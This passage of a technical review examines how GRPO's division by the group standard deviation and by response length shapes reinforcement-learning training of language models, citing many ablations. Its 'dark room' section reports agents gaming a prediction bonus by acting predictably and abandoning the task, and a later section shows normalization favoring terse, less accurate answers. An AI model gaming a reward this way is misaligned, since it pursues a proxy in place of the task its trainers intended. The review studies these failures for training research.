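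If one of the eight answers had been wrong, the standard deviation would have been about 0.33, and the advantage gap between the longest and shortest correct answers would have been about 0.02 instead of 3.06. Groups without a wrong answer become more common as the model improves, and at a success rate of 95% they make up 66% of groups of eight.

Without the length penalty, every advantage in such a group would be zero. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of GRPO's instability late in training to the disappearance of relative advantages. Its method samples more answers to questions the model fails. A length penalty also produces nonzero advantages, but in a group of correct answers they reflect only length.

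### An agent in a dark room

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested what a side reward does when the main reward usually ties. The title refers to an old puzzle about why, if brains minimize surprise as some theories hold, animals don't retreat to a dark room where nothing unexpected happens.

The main experiments used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with the language models Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B. An agent had up to 50 steps to finish a task and earned 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step it also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether certain objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what the agent then saw and gave it a score $\Phi_t$ between 0 and 1. The bonus for the step was

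$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1 .$$

The terms of this bonus cancel when summed over an episode, leaving $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$, which is never larger than 0.1, so the bonus looks harmless. It also resembles a kind of reward shaping that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but that proof does not apply here because the score depends on the agent's own predictions.

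With ordinary GRPO and this bonus, the 4B model's success rate rose to 34% by step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. The 8B model reached zero at step 65 and the 1.7B model at step 30. In all three cases, prediction accuracy ended at 1.000 and every episode ran to the 50-step limit. Replays show that the collapsed 1.7B model got this result by visiting an average of 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeating its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy model, so a trainer who tracked only invalid moves would have seen an improvement.

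Wang then changed one ingredient at a time. The table gives the success of the final 4B models on 140 games.

| Training | Prediction bonus | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 42.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.7% |
| GRPO without division by σ | Yes | 52.9% |
| GRPO without division by σ | No | 57.9% |
| GRPO, dropping groups in which every attempt failed | Yes | 40.7% |

Removing only the division restored baseline performance. The bonus still did not help, since the model trained without it did at least as well. Each figure has a sampling error of about ±8 points, so the ranking of the runs that did not collapse is unreliable, but the collapse is far larger than that error.

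Changing the coefficient $\lambda$ made no difference, as expected from the algebra. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the final success rates were 1%, 0% and 1%. Larger groups did not prevent the collapse either. Success reached zero at step 85 with groups of four, step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of 16.

### Pooled steps and a feedback loop

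Advantages of 7 to 9 were possible because this training framework counts each step as a separate sample, and by default GRPO computes one mean and one standard deviation over all the steps in a group. The software computed the standard deviation with $n-1$, which limits any advantage among $n$ samples to $(n-1)/\sqrt n$. Four attempts of 50 steps make a pool of 200 samples, for which the limit is about 14. If the software had compared four whole attempts instead, the limit would have been 1.5.

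Pooling also explains why the small episode total did not prevent the problem. The software compares the bonuses of single steps, not episode totals, and these bonuses vary as long as some predictions are right and others wrong. A correct prediction earns more than a wrong one whatever the previous score was, so training favors steps with predictable results.

The effect then reinforces itself. When all four attempts fail, the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions are the only rewards that differ, and training makes the agent more predictable. A predictable agent explores less and succeeds less often, so more groups contain only failures. In the run with groups of eight, the share of such groups rose from roughly 55% to 100% and stayed there while the success rate was zero. In healthy runs, the share fell to about 25%.

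Removing the division by the standard deviation does not restore a model that has already collapsed. Wang switched a collapsed model to mean-centered advantages and trained it for another 50 steps, but all 11 evaluations still gave zero. Every attempt failed and nearly every prediction was correct, so rewards varied too little within a group to give the model almost any signal for recovering. Gradually reducing the bonus to zero worked only if the reduction finished before performance began to decline.

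Comparing other estimators narrows down the cause. With the same bonus, the agent kept doing the task under PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ (which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch). It stopped doing the task under GiGPO, a variant that adds comparisons between individual steps but still divides within groups. The defense of normalization as an adaptive step size therefore holds only if reward differences within a group reflect how well the answers do the task.

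### How far the result reaches

All eleven runs that kept this bonus under unmodified group normalization collapsed, across several model sizes, coefficients and group sizes. The study lists 74 training runs, a few of them unfinished. Wang recorded predictions in advance under cryptographic digests so that readers can check which ones failed. One failed prediction was that weaker models would collapse earlier and the 8B model last, but the 4B model lasted longest.

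The collapse also occurred in WebShop, a simulated online store. With a small catalog, the bonus cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4%. Because the main reward here is a graded score, it is enough for the task scores in a group to differ less than the bonuses do, even if the attempts don't all fail identically. In a third environment, built for the study, the 1.7B model barely exceeded random play without the bonus, so there was little success for the bonus to reduce.

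Wang cautions that the coefficient test is not conclusive. The penalty for invalid actions was also 0.1, and if it had dominated the pool, changing $\lambda$ would also have made no difference. The runs did not record how much of the spread came from the bonus and how much from the penalty. The stronger evidence that adding the bonus caused the collapse is that the baseline runs had the same penalty and stayed stable.

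Most of the runs that isolate the mechanism used a single random seed. All comparisons used one model family, one agent framework and one kind of prediction bonus, at a quarter of the usual training budget. A different bonus may do less damage. When the bonus rewarded only improvements in accuracy, the 4B model scored 32.1%, below the baseline but far from zero.

A side objective can also make an agent fail when it isn't part of the advantage. Wang added supervised training on correct predictions to the reinforcement update. The 4B model's success rose to between 52% and 69% across three seeds, compared with 41% to 49% for the baseline. Training on shuffled or random text worked at least as well, so the gain did not come from knowledge of the environment. But with the 8B model, two of the three seeds trained on correct predictions fell to zero success. Removing the division prevented the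 collapse caused by side rewards, but it does not make every extra objective safe.

### Noise in near-ties

The difference that remains in a tied group can also be plain error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward as

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is the reward model's error, with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the rewards is then about $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and normalization scales it to one whether it consists mostly of quality or mostly of error.

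Suppose the reward model's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt. On one prompt, the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, so error makes up 1% of the reward variance. On another, the answers are almost equally good, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and error makes up 99%. Under mean-centering, the second prompt's advantages are about a tenth the size of the first's. Normalization makes them equally large, so the second prompt has ten times as much influence relative to the first as it did under mean-centering. The proportion of error within each prompt stays the same.

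Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, express this as a lower bound on the noise in the gradient. In the notation above, with $G$ answers per prompt, the expected squared error of the normalized gradient estimate is at least

$$\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\text{Var}(r)}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\rVert^2\big] .$$

The ratio $\tau^2/\text{Var}(r)$ can never exceed 1, because $\text{Var}(r)$ includes the error variance $\tau^2$. Their description of the noise as growing in inverse proportion to the reward variance therefore holds only up to a point, and the bound doesn't show the noise growing without limit as answers become more alike. In the example, the ratio is 0.0099 on the first prompt and 0.99 on the second. Without the division, the corresponding factor is $\tau^2 = 0.01$ on both, so normalization leaves the noise on the informative prompt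 almost unchanged and multiplies it by 99 on the uninformative one.

The best direct test is an ablation by Li, Zhang and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, in groups of eight answers, with a reward model that gives graded scores. One pair of runs rewarded quality alone. The other pair used DARLING, which multiplies quality by a measure of how much an answer differs in meaning from the rest of its group. The first two measures below are win rates according to a judge model, and the last counts distinct answers to open-ended prompts.

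| Reward | Division by σ | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × difference | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × difference | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons, and the exception is within the error range. It had little effect on mathematics questions scored as right or wrong. This fits the noise explanation, since an automatic checker makes few errors. But the team did not measure the reward model's error. Right-or-wrong rewards also limit how much the standard deviation can vary between groups, which would reduce the effect of the division even if the checker were noisy.

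Noise alone does less harm than a side reward the agent can exploit, because magnified noise slows learning but a magnified side reward teaches the agent to pursue something other than the task. In a control run, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random ones of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. The success rate fell to 23.4%, about 26 points below the baseline, but never collapsed.

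One response is to discard the prompts whose rewards vary least. Wang, Gui and colleagues tried this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It raised the best success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 17% to 38% and prevented a collapse. Their main explanation is that where rewards barely differ, the update is dominated by the terms that keep the model close to its starting point and its outputs varied, and those terms are the same whatever the prompt. This explanation does not depend on the division by the standard deviation. A filter based on observed variance cannot distinguish a prompt with large differences in quality from one with large scoring errors.

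### The format that went unlearned

Trainers sometimes need to magnify a side reward. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. They tested the models on a standard tool-calling benchmark and averaged the results of five training runs for each method.

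| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by σ | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model learned to choose tools about as well as before but never learned the format. This is the clearest evidence against always removing the standard deviation, and with five runs, an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain it.

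The scales of the two rewards partly explain the failure. Correctness has a range of 6 and format a range of 1, and mean-centering preserves that ratio. In groups where correctness ties, normalization raises format to full strength, as it did with the prediction bonus, but here the trainer wanted the model to pursue the magnified reward. This explanation is incomplete, because the mean-centered update still rewards correct format. Perhaps 100 steps were too few, or the updates for correctness worked against those for format. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to instability and do not test whether a larger weight on format would have prevented it.

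Their own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} .$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward for answer $i$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group, and $w_k$ is its weight. A final step normalizes these advantages over the whole batch.

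GDPO is meant to fix a problem with ordinary GRPO, which gives different combinations of rewards the same advantages. With two answers and two right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the answers' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO assigns advantages twice as large in the second case, because the better answer earns both rewards. Mean-centering alone also distinguishes the two cases. Liu, Dong and colleagues object that mean-centering produces fewer distinct advantage values than GDPO in larger groups, but the number of distinct values is a weak measure of quality, since an estimator can assign different values to answers that deserve equal credit. The accuracy and format results are better evidence for their method.

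Normalizing each reward separately restores the effect of the weights. If the main reward ties within a group, a side reward with weight 0.01 contributes advantages of about 0.01 instead of 1. But each reward still loses its own scale, so normalization stretches a side reward that barely differs between answers to the full size its weight allows. If the main reward ties in every group of a batch, every advantage is proportional to the side reward's weight. The final division by the batch's standard deviation then cancels that weight, and the side reward again produces advantages of about 1.

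Wang tried a method of this type on the prediction bonus, capping its contribution at 0.1. The agents did not collapse, but two seeds scored 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for the matching baselines. Size alone does not explain the damage, because the bonus had contributed slightly larger advantages in the healthy mean-centered run, about 0.098 compared with 0.066 to 0.077. The pressure from the bonus fades under mean-centering as the differences shrink, while separate normalization keeps restoring it.

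### When a side goal beats the task

The main reward ties most often when a task is too hard or nearly mastered, so a side reward has the most influence in those cases. The side reward does harm if the policy can earn it by acting in ways that make success less likely.

For example, suppose a policy answers carefully half the time, with a 95% chance of being right, and tersely the other half, with an 85% chance. A terse answer earns a bonus of 0.01. Its expected reward is 0.86, compared with 0.95 for a careful answer, and RLOO gives it an expected advantage of −0.045. With normalization and groups of eight, the calculated expected advantage is about +0.29. In 43% of groups every answer is right, so any difference in reward comes from the bonus, and normalization scales up that small difference into a large advantage for terse answers. The remaining groups favor careful answers, but too weakly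 to offset this. RLOO would favor terse answers only if the bonus exceeded 0.1, but normalization favors them here for almost any positive bonus.

As with the disaster-prone answer, frequent small gains come with an occasional larger loss. This matters most for reliability when the loss is a safety failure. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case in a planner for self-driving cars, which is not a language model but generates movements one token at a time. After the planner had learned from human driving, nearly 80% of its groups contained no safety violation, and rewards within those groups differed mainly in secondary goals such as comfort. Normalization made the advantages in these groups comparable to those in groups with a violation. Tang's team replaced the standard deviation with a fixed constant so that groups with violations kept their larger influence.

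Lowering the weight of a side reward, the obvious remedy, can have little effect even where the weight does not cancel. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The rate rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25. Cancellation cannot fully explain this, since GDPO keeps the weights. Staying under the limit was also much easier than solving the problems, and in runs with a smaller model both methods reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps.

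Giving the length reward only for correct answers led to higher accuracy than the ordinary length reward. On AIME problems, the model was right 55.4% of the time before training. After GRPO training, it was right 50.2% of the time with the ordinary reward and 53.3% with the conditional one. After GDPO training, the figures were 53.1% and 57.7%. But the conditional reward also raised the share of GRPO's answers over the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2%.

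The condition works because wrong answers now earn no length reward, so a group containing only wrong answers produces no learning signal and does not teach the model to give short wrong answers. The condition does not help when every answer is correct and some exceed the limit. The length reward is then again the only difference between the answers, and its weight again has no effect in ordinary GRPO.

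## Length: why wrong answers grew longer

Language models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds, and wrong answers can grow more than correct ones. One cause is that the original form of GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length, a step separate from dividing by the group's standard deviation. This favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

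### The weight of a single token

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The policy gradient therefore gives every token of response $i$ the full advantage $A_i$, and a long response has more total influence than a short one. Dividing by the length $|y_i|$ changes each token's weight to $A_i/|y_i|$, so responses with advantages of equal size have equal total influence.

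Suppose two of four answers to a question are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. The table gives the weight of one token when the correct pair and the wrong pair each contain a 500-token answer and a 2,000-token answer.

| Answer | Without division by length | With division by length |
|---|---|---|
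| Correct, 500 tokens | +1 | +0.002 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −1 | −0.002 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0005 |

Dividing by length gives each token in the short correct answer four times the reinforcement of a token in the long correct one. Each token in the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in the short wrong one.

A short calculation shows which objective this implies. Leave out $\sigma$, which is the same for every answer to a question, and hold the success rate $p$ at its current value. The average update is then

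$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-p}{|y|}\right].$$

Training proceeds as if the reward were $(r-p)/|y|$. A wrong answer gets a reward of $-p/|y|$, which moves toward zero as the answer gets longer. The policy can therefore raise its effective reward by lengthening its wrong answers, without becoming more accurate.

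Dividing by length can even rank a less accurate method above a more accurate one. Suppose a policy is right half the time overall, but one of its methods takes 500 tokens and is right 30% of the time, and another takes 2,000 tokens and is right 20% of the time. Their effective rewards are $-0.2/500 = -0.0004$ and $-0.3/2000 = -0.00015$, so training discourages the more accurate method more strongly.

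The group baseline does not cause wrong answers to grow longer. Its average contribution to the update is zero without the division by length, but it need not be zero when each response's weight depends on its length.

### When to stop writing

A model ends its answer by producing a special stop token. Suppose it has written 500 tokens and can either stop or continue to 2,000, and its chance of being right is $a$ in both cases. If the policy's average chance of being right is $p$, both choices have an expected advantage of $a - p$, so training favors neither unless the advantage is divided by length. With that division, the expected weight is $(a-p)/500$ for stopping and $(a-p)/2000$ for continuing. When $a < p$, both weights are negative, and the weight for stopping is more negative. Training then teaches the model to keep writing when its answer is less likely than average to be right,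 even though the extra text does not help.

Training makes the policy more likely to stop when a draft is more likely than average to be right, so the effect on average length depends on how common such drafts are. Suppose a share $p$ of drafts are certain to be right and the rest are certain to be wrong, with a separate adjustable score for stopping in each case. Training raises the score for right drafts and lowers the score for wrong ones by the same amount. If both cases start with the same chance of stopping, the change in average length is proportional to $1-2p$, so answers get longer on questions the policy usually fails and shorter on questions it usually solves. If a single score governed both cases, the two effects would cancel.

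An experiment with a vision-language model fits this pattern. In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) sorted geometry questions by how often Qwen2.5-VL solved them in eight attempts. Training only on hard questions made responses much longer but only slightly more accurate, while training only on easy ones made them shorter and more accurate. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the division by length. But longer reasoning may also earn more reward on hard questions, and they did not report a run without the division.

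Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the explanation based on division. They object that a longer response also adds terms to the sum being divided, so its loss need not shrink. This is true of the loss, but the weight of each token in the update still falls. They prove instead that a negative advantage always lowers the probability of the stop token that ended the response, which encourages longer answers. This holds with or without the division, but the proof covers only that token. A negative advantage on a 2,000-token answer also discourages the tokens that continued it past the 500th. Without the division, these effects balance unless length affects accuracy. They also show that GRPO generally reinforces the shorter of two correct answers more, but this result depends on the ratio of the two lengths, which comes from the division.

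### Training without the division

To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from MATH, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. At first, reward and response length rose together in both runs. Under GRPO, length kept increasing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On five mathematical benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was similar.

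When the comparison was repeated on Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO again raised accuracy and response length together, which could suggest that the model was learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

The length bias explains only part of the growth, because answers also became longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. A model may get more questions right by writing out more steps, and any estimator would reinforce that. DeepSeek's published objective for R1 does not divide by length, so dividing by length could have contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's answers only if the code differed from the formula.

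Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so these runs do not isolate the effect of removing the division by length. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, changed only how the loss is averaged and kept the division by the standard deviation. When they averaged the loss within each response on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers became much longer than correct ones and training was unstable. Training was stable when they used the same method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already fine-tuned on long reasoning.

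They attribute the difference to how much length varied among answers to the same prompt, because the weights $1/|y|$ differ more when lengths vary more. Early in training, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for the first model and 0.45 times the mean for the second.

### The same division in other algorithms

Liu and colleagues found that five open-source PPO implementations (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divide the loss by response length, which PPO's published objective does not do. This mismatch predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that it comes from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of fixed length, so averaging over a block divides by a constant. In reinforcement learning, the same averaging function divides by each response's own length.

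The length bias can also arise in PPO, which estimates its baseline with a value model instead of a group of answers. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every answer earned −0.5. The loss fell as the answers grew longer. PPO passes credit for the final reward backward through the response, and in their setup the credit fades by 5% per token. The total credit is therefore about 20 times the final error, whatever the response's length, and averaging it over $T$ tokens leaves a penalty proportional to $1/T$. Loss and length moved as this calculation predicts, but the experiment did not include a run without the averaging.

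DRPO, another method that Nohara and colleagues tested, also averages each response's log-probability over its tokens but does not use GRPO's group advantage. It was also unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and its wrong answers ended up much longer than its correct ones.

RLOO code can have the same flaw. The leave-one-out formula determines a response's advantage but not how the software combines the losses of its tokens. If a trainer passes RLOO advantages to a loss function that averages over the tokens in each response, the update favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. The version of RLOO in *Back to Basics* avoids this because it treats the whole response as one action and sums the log-probabilities of its tokens.

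### What each remedy favors

The simplest fix is to divide every response's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of tokens a response may have. All tokens with the same advantage then have the same weight, as the policy gradient requires. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work and only change the size of the gradient. The exact value matters even less with AdamW, a common optimizer that adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent gradients. In *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026) find that AdamW makes training largely insensitive to the scale of rewards. AdamW cannot correct unequal weights between responses, because those change the gradient's direction as well as its size.

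Fontana's team also found that unequal weights within a group bias the update on the opening tokens that the responses share. Suppose two correct answers of 500 tokens and two wrong answers of 2,000 tokens all start with the same word. With equal weights, the advantages on that word cancel. With division by length, they add up to $2 \times 0.002 - 2 \times 0.0005 = +0.003$, so training reinforces the word even though it led to right and wrong answers equally often.

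*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, which uses a constant divisor, as reducing bias but making gradients noisier. The noise arises partly because a few very long responses can dominate an update.

DAPO divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so tokens with the same advantage have equal weight within a group. That weight still depends slightly on response length, because each response adds to the total. If 15 answers average 1,000 tokens and the sixteenth grows from 500 to 2,000, every token's weight falls by 9%. Under GRPO, the weight of the sixteenth answer's tokens would fall by 75%. DAPO also gives less weight to each token in questions with long answers. A token counts a quarter as much in a group that averages 4,000 tokens per answer as in one that averages 1,000.

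Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object that equal token weights let the side with more tokens, correct or wrong, dominate. If two correct answers have 500 and 1,000 tokens and two wrong ones have 1,500 and 3,000, the wrong answers contain three quarters of the tokens and so receive three quarters of the total weight. Their method averages over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then combines the two averages in proportion to the number of answers on each side. The table shows the relative weight of one token in this group.

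| Divisor | Correct, 500 | Correct, 1,000 | Wrong, 1,500 | Wrong, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response's own length (GRPO) | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Constant, or all tokens in the group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate averages for correct and wrong answers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, all correct answers share one weight per token and all wrong answers share another, regardless of length. With right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, this has the same effect as rescaling the reward and shifting it by a constant, so the average update for a question still points along the gradient of its success rate. However, balanced averaging gives more weight to questions with short answers.

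The imbalance that Huang's team criticizes does not bias the average update when the divisor is constant, because the exact policy gradient contains it too. Part of the team's evidence of harm is a training loss that stayed well above zero under token averaging, which indicates that wrong answers are longer but not that training is going badly. Group advantages add up to zero, so before any update the loss averaged by response is exactly zero, while the loss averaged by token is positive whenever wrong answers are longer (0.5 in the group above).

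Accuracy is a better test. Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics questions, with groups of 16 and normalized advantages throughout. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks after 500 steps.

| Model and training set | By response | By token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
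| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Balanced averaging had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings, though some leads were only 0.3 points. Peak accuracy during training, averaged over the four settings, differed by only 0.3 points between the three methods, so balanced averaging helped mainly by avoiding a later decline. Huang's team expects averaging by token to work better when response lengths vary widely, and averaging by response to work better when wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. Nohara's team saw instability on a model with widely varying lengths, which is consistent with the first prediction.

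Removing the division by length can also make answers longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO, a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO's gradient also contains the factor $1/|y|$, and in practice its clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors the shorter ones. In a controlled comparison on a vision-language model, responses grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias minor in ordinary GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance.

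Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Under LUSPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base's responses averaged 3,940 tokens, up from 2,611 under GSPO, and its average accuracy rose from 37.3% to 41.3%. The vision-language model's responses grew even under GSPO when Liu, Yin and colleagues added harder mathematics questions to its training set.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a similar shortening in a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so averaging within each response pushed the model toward listing fewer objects. The developers divided by a constant instead.

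Advice to practitioners is still inconsistent. *What Broke & Why* says that averaging the loss over all tokens spreads the penalty on a long wrong answer thinly, and recommends averaging within each response first. This is backwards, because averaging within each response makes the penalty per token depend on the response's length. The guide also recommends checking how the trainer's code averages the loss, which is sound advice.

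### Other reasons wrong answers are long

Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones in many models, with or without reinforcement learning. Fatemi and colleagues measured the average number of tokens on MATH-500.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 |
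| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 |

Difficult questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, and a model that gets stuck may repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. A length gap between wrong and correct answers after training therefore does not by itself show that the loss caused it. Testing this requires changing how the loss is averaged while keeping the questions fixed.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, varied which answers the model learned from. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. The same happened under a simpler method that raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones, without computing advantages from rewards. When the model learned only from correct answers, wrong answers stayed about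 as long as correct ones.

Samineni's team attributes the longer wrong answers to the combination of giving every token equal credit and scaling by length. Their results show that learning from wrong answers matters, but they did not test the scaling separately. They also compared wrong answers from different sets of puzzles. The model trained with GRPO solved 71.4% of the test puzzles and the model trained only on correct answers solved 53.6%, so the puzzles the GRPO model failed were probably harder on average and may have needed longer attempts.

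Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, provide indirect evidence that removing the bias may change little in a model that already writes long answers. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on correct answers only or on wrong answers only. By the algebra, GRPO's division should lengthen responses when the model trains on wrong answers. Limiting responses to 8,192 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 5.3 points for the model trained on wrong answers and by 3.8 points for the one trained on correct answers. With Dr. GRPO's correction, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points. If the division had been the main reason that training on wrong answers made the model depend on long responses, the correction should have reduced the 5.3-point loss much more.

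Nohara and colleagues trained models with different length penalties and found that accuracy often peaked at a medium length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with the best penalty, using about 6,600 tokens per answer, and 19.5% without a penalty, using more than 12,000. The version without a penalty used DAPO's token averaging, which does not divide by each response's length, so that division did not cause its long answers. As length increased, the model's most frequent answer to a question was more often correct, but its individual answers varied more. Longer responses can therefore help a user who takes a majority vote, even when they make a single answer less accurate.

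Longer wrong answers would matter for honesty if they were more convincing than short ones. The training experiments described here used automatic checks of the final result, so they measured accuracy and token use, not the effect on readers. If a human or model grader gives higher scores to longer wrong answers, the preference for length is in the reward itself, and RLOO with a constant divisor will reinforce it too.

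## Training objectives that choose a risk attitude on purpose

Dividing by the standard deviation or by response length gives training an unintended risk attitude. Three methods instead start from a deliberately chosen risk attitude and derive the advantage from it. Risk-Sensitive GRPO emphasizes the best answers to each prompt, RiskPO emphasizes low-scoring sets of questions, and RVPO penalizes answers that do well on some criteria and badly on others.

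### Seeking risk among the answers to one prompt

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, replace each prompt's expected reward with

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big] .$$

This formula comes from *exponential utility*, which averages $e^{\beta r}$ instead of the reward $r$. Taking the logarithm of that average and dividing by $\beta$ gives the certain reward that is worth as much as the random one. The result approaches the mean reward as $\beta$ approaches zero, the highest possible reward as $\beta$ grows, and the lowest as $\beta$ becomes very negative. An even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.72 at $\beta = 2$ and 0.28 at $\beta = -2$.

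The gradient of this objective leads to the advantage used in Risk-Sensitive GRPO (RS-GRPO):

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j e^{\beta r_j}} - 1\right).$$

Jiang's team uses positive values of $\beta$ and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the advantages of correct and wrong answers in two groups of eight.

| Correct answers in the group | Mean-centered: correct / wrong | RS-GRPO, β = 2: correct / wrong |
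|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +0.92 / −0.31 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.14 / −0.41 |

In each row, the RS-GRPO advantages are the mean-centered ones times a single factor, 1.23 in the harder group and 0.55 in the easier one. This holds for any group with right-or-wrong rewards. In large groups the factor is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\beta\,\big(1+p\,(e^{\beta}-1)\big)} ,$$

which for $\beta = 2$ falls from 3.19 near $p = 0$ to 0.76 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.43 near $p = 1$. So with right-or-wrong rewards, the risk-seeking objective does not change which answers to a question training favors. It gives hard questions more weight and easy ones less. The arcsine objective of GRPO also gives extra weight to hard questions, but it does the same for nearly solved ones.

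Jiang and colleagues argue for seeking risk because, when rewards are graded, ordinary policy-gradient training can let a common, decent action crowd out a rare, better one. They simulated a choice among 100 actions, the best worth 1.0 and another worth 0.6, and started the policy close to the action worth 0.6. The policy stayed there when $\beta$ was below 4 and found the best action when $\beta$ was 4 or more. They also prove that a large enough $\beta$ prevents a decent action from crowding out a better one, but that raising $\beta$ beyond some point slows progress.

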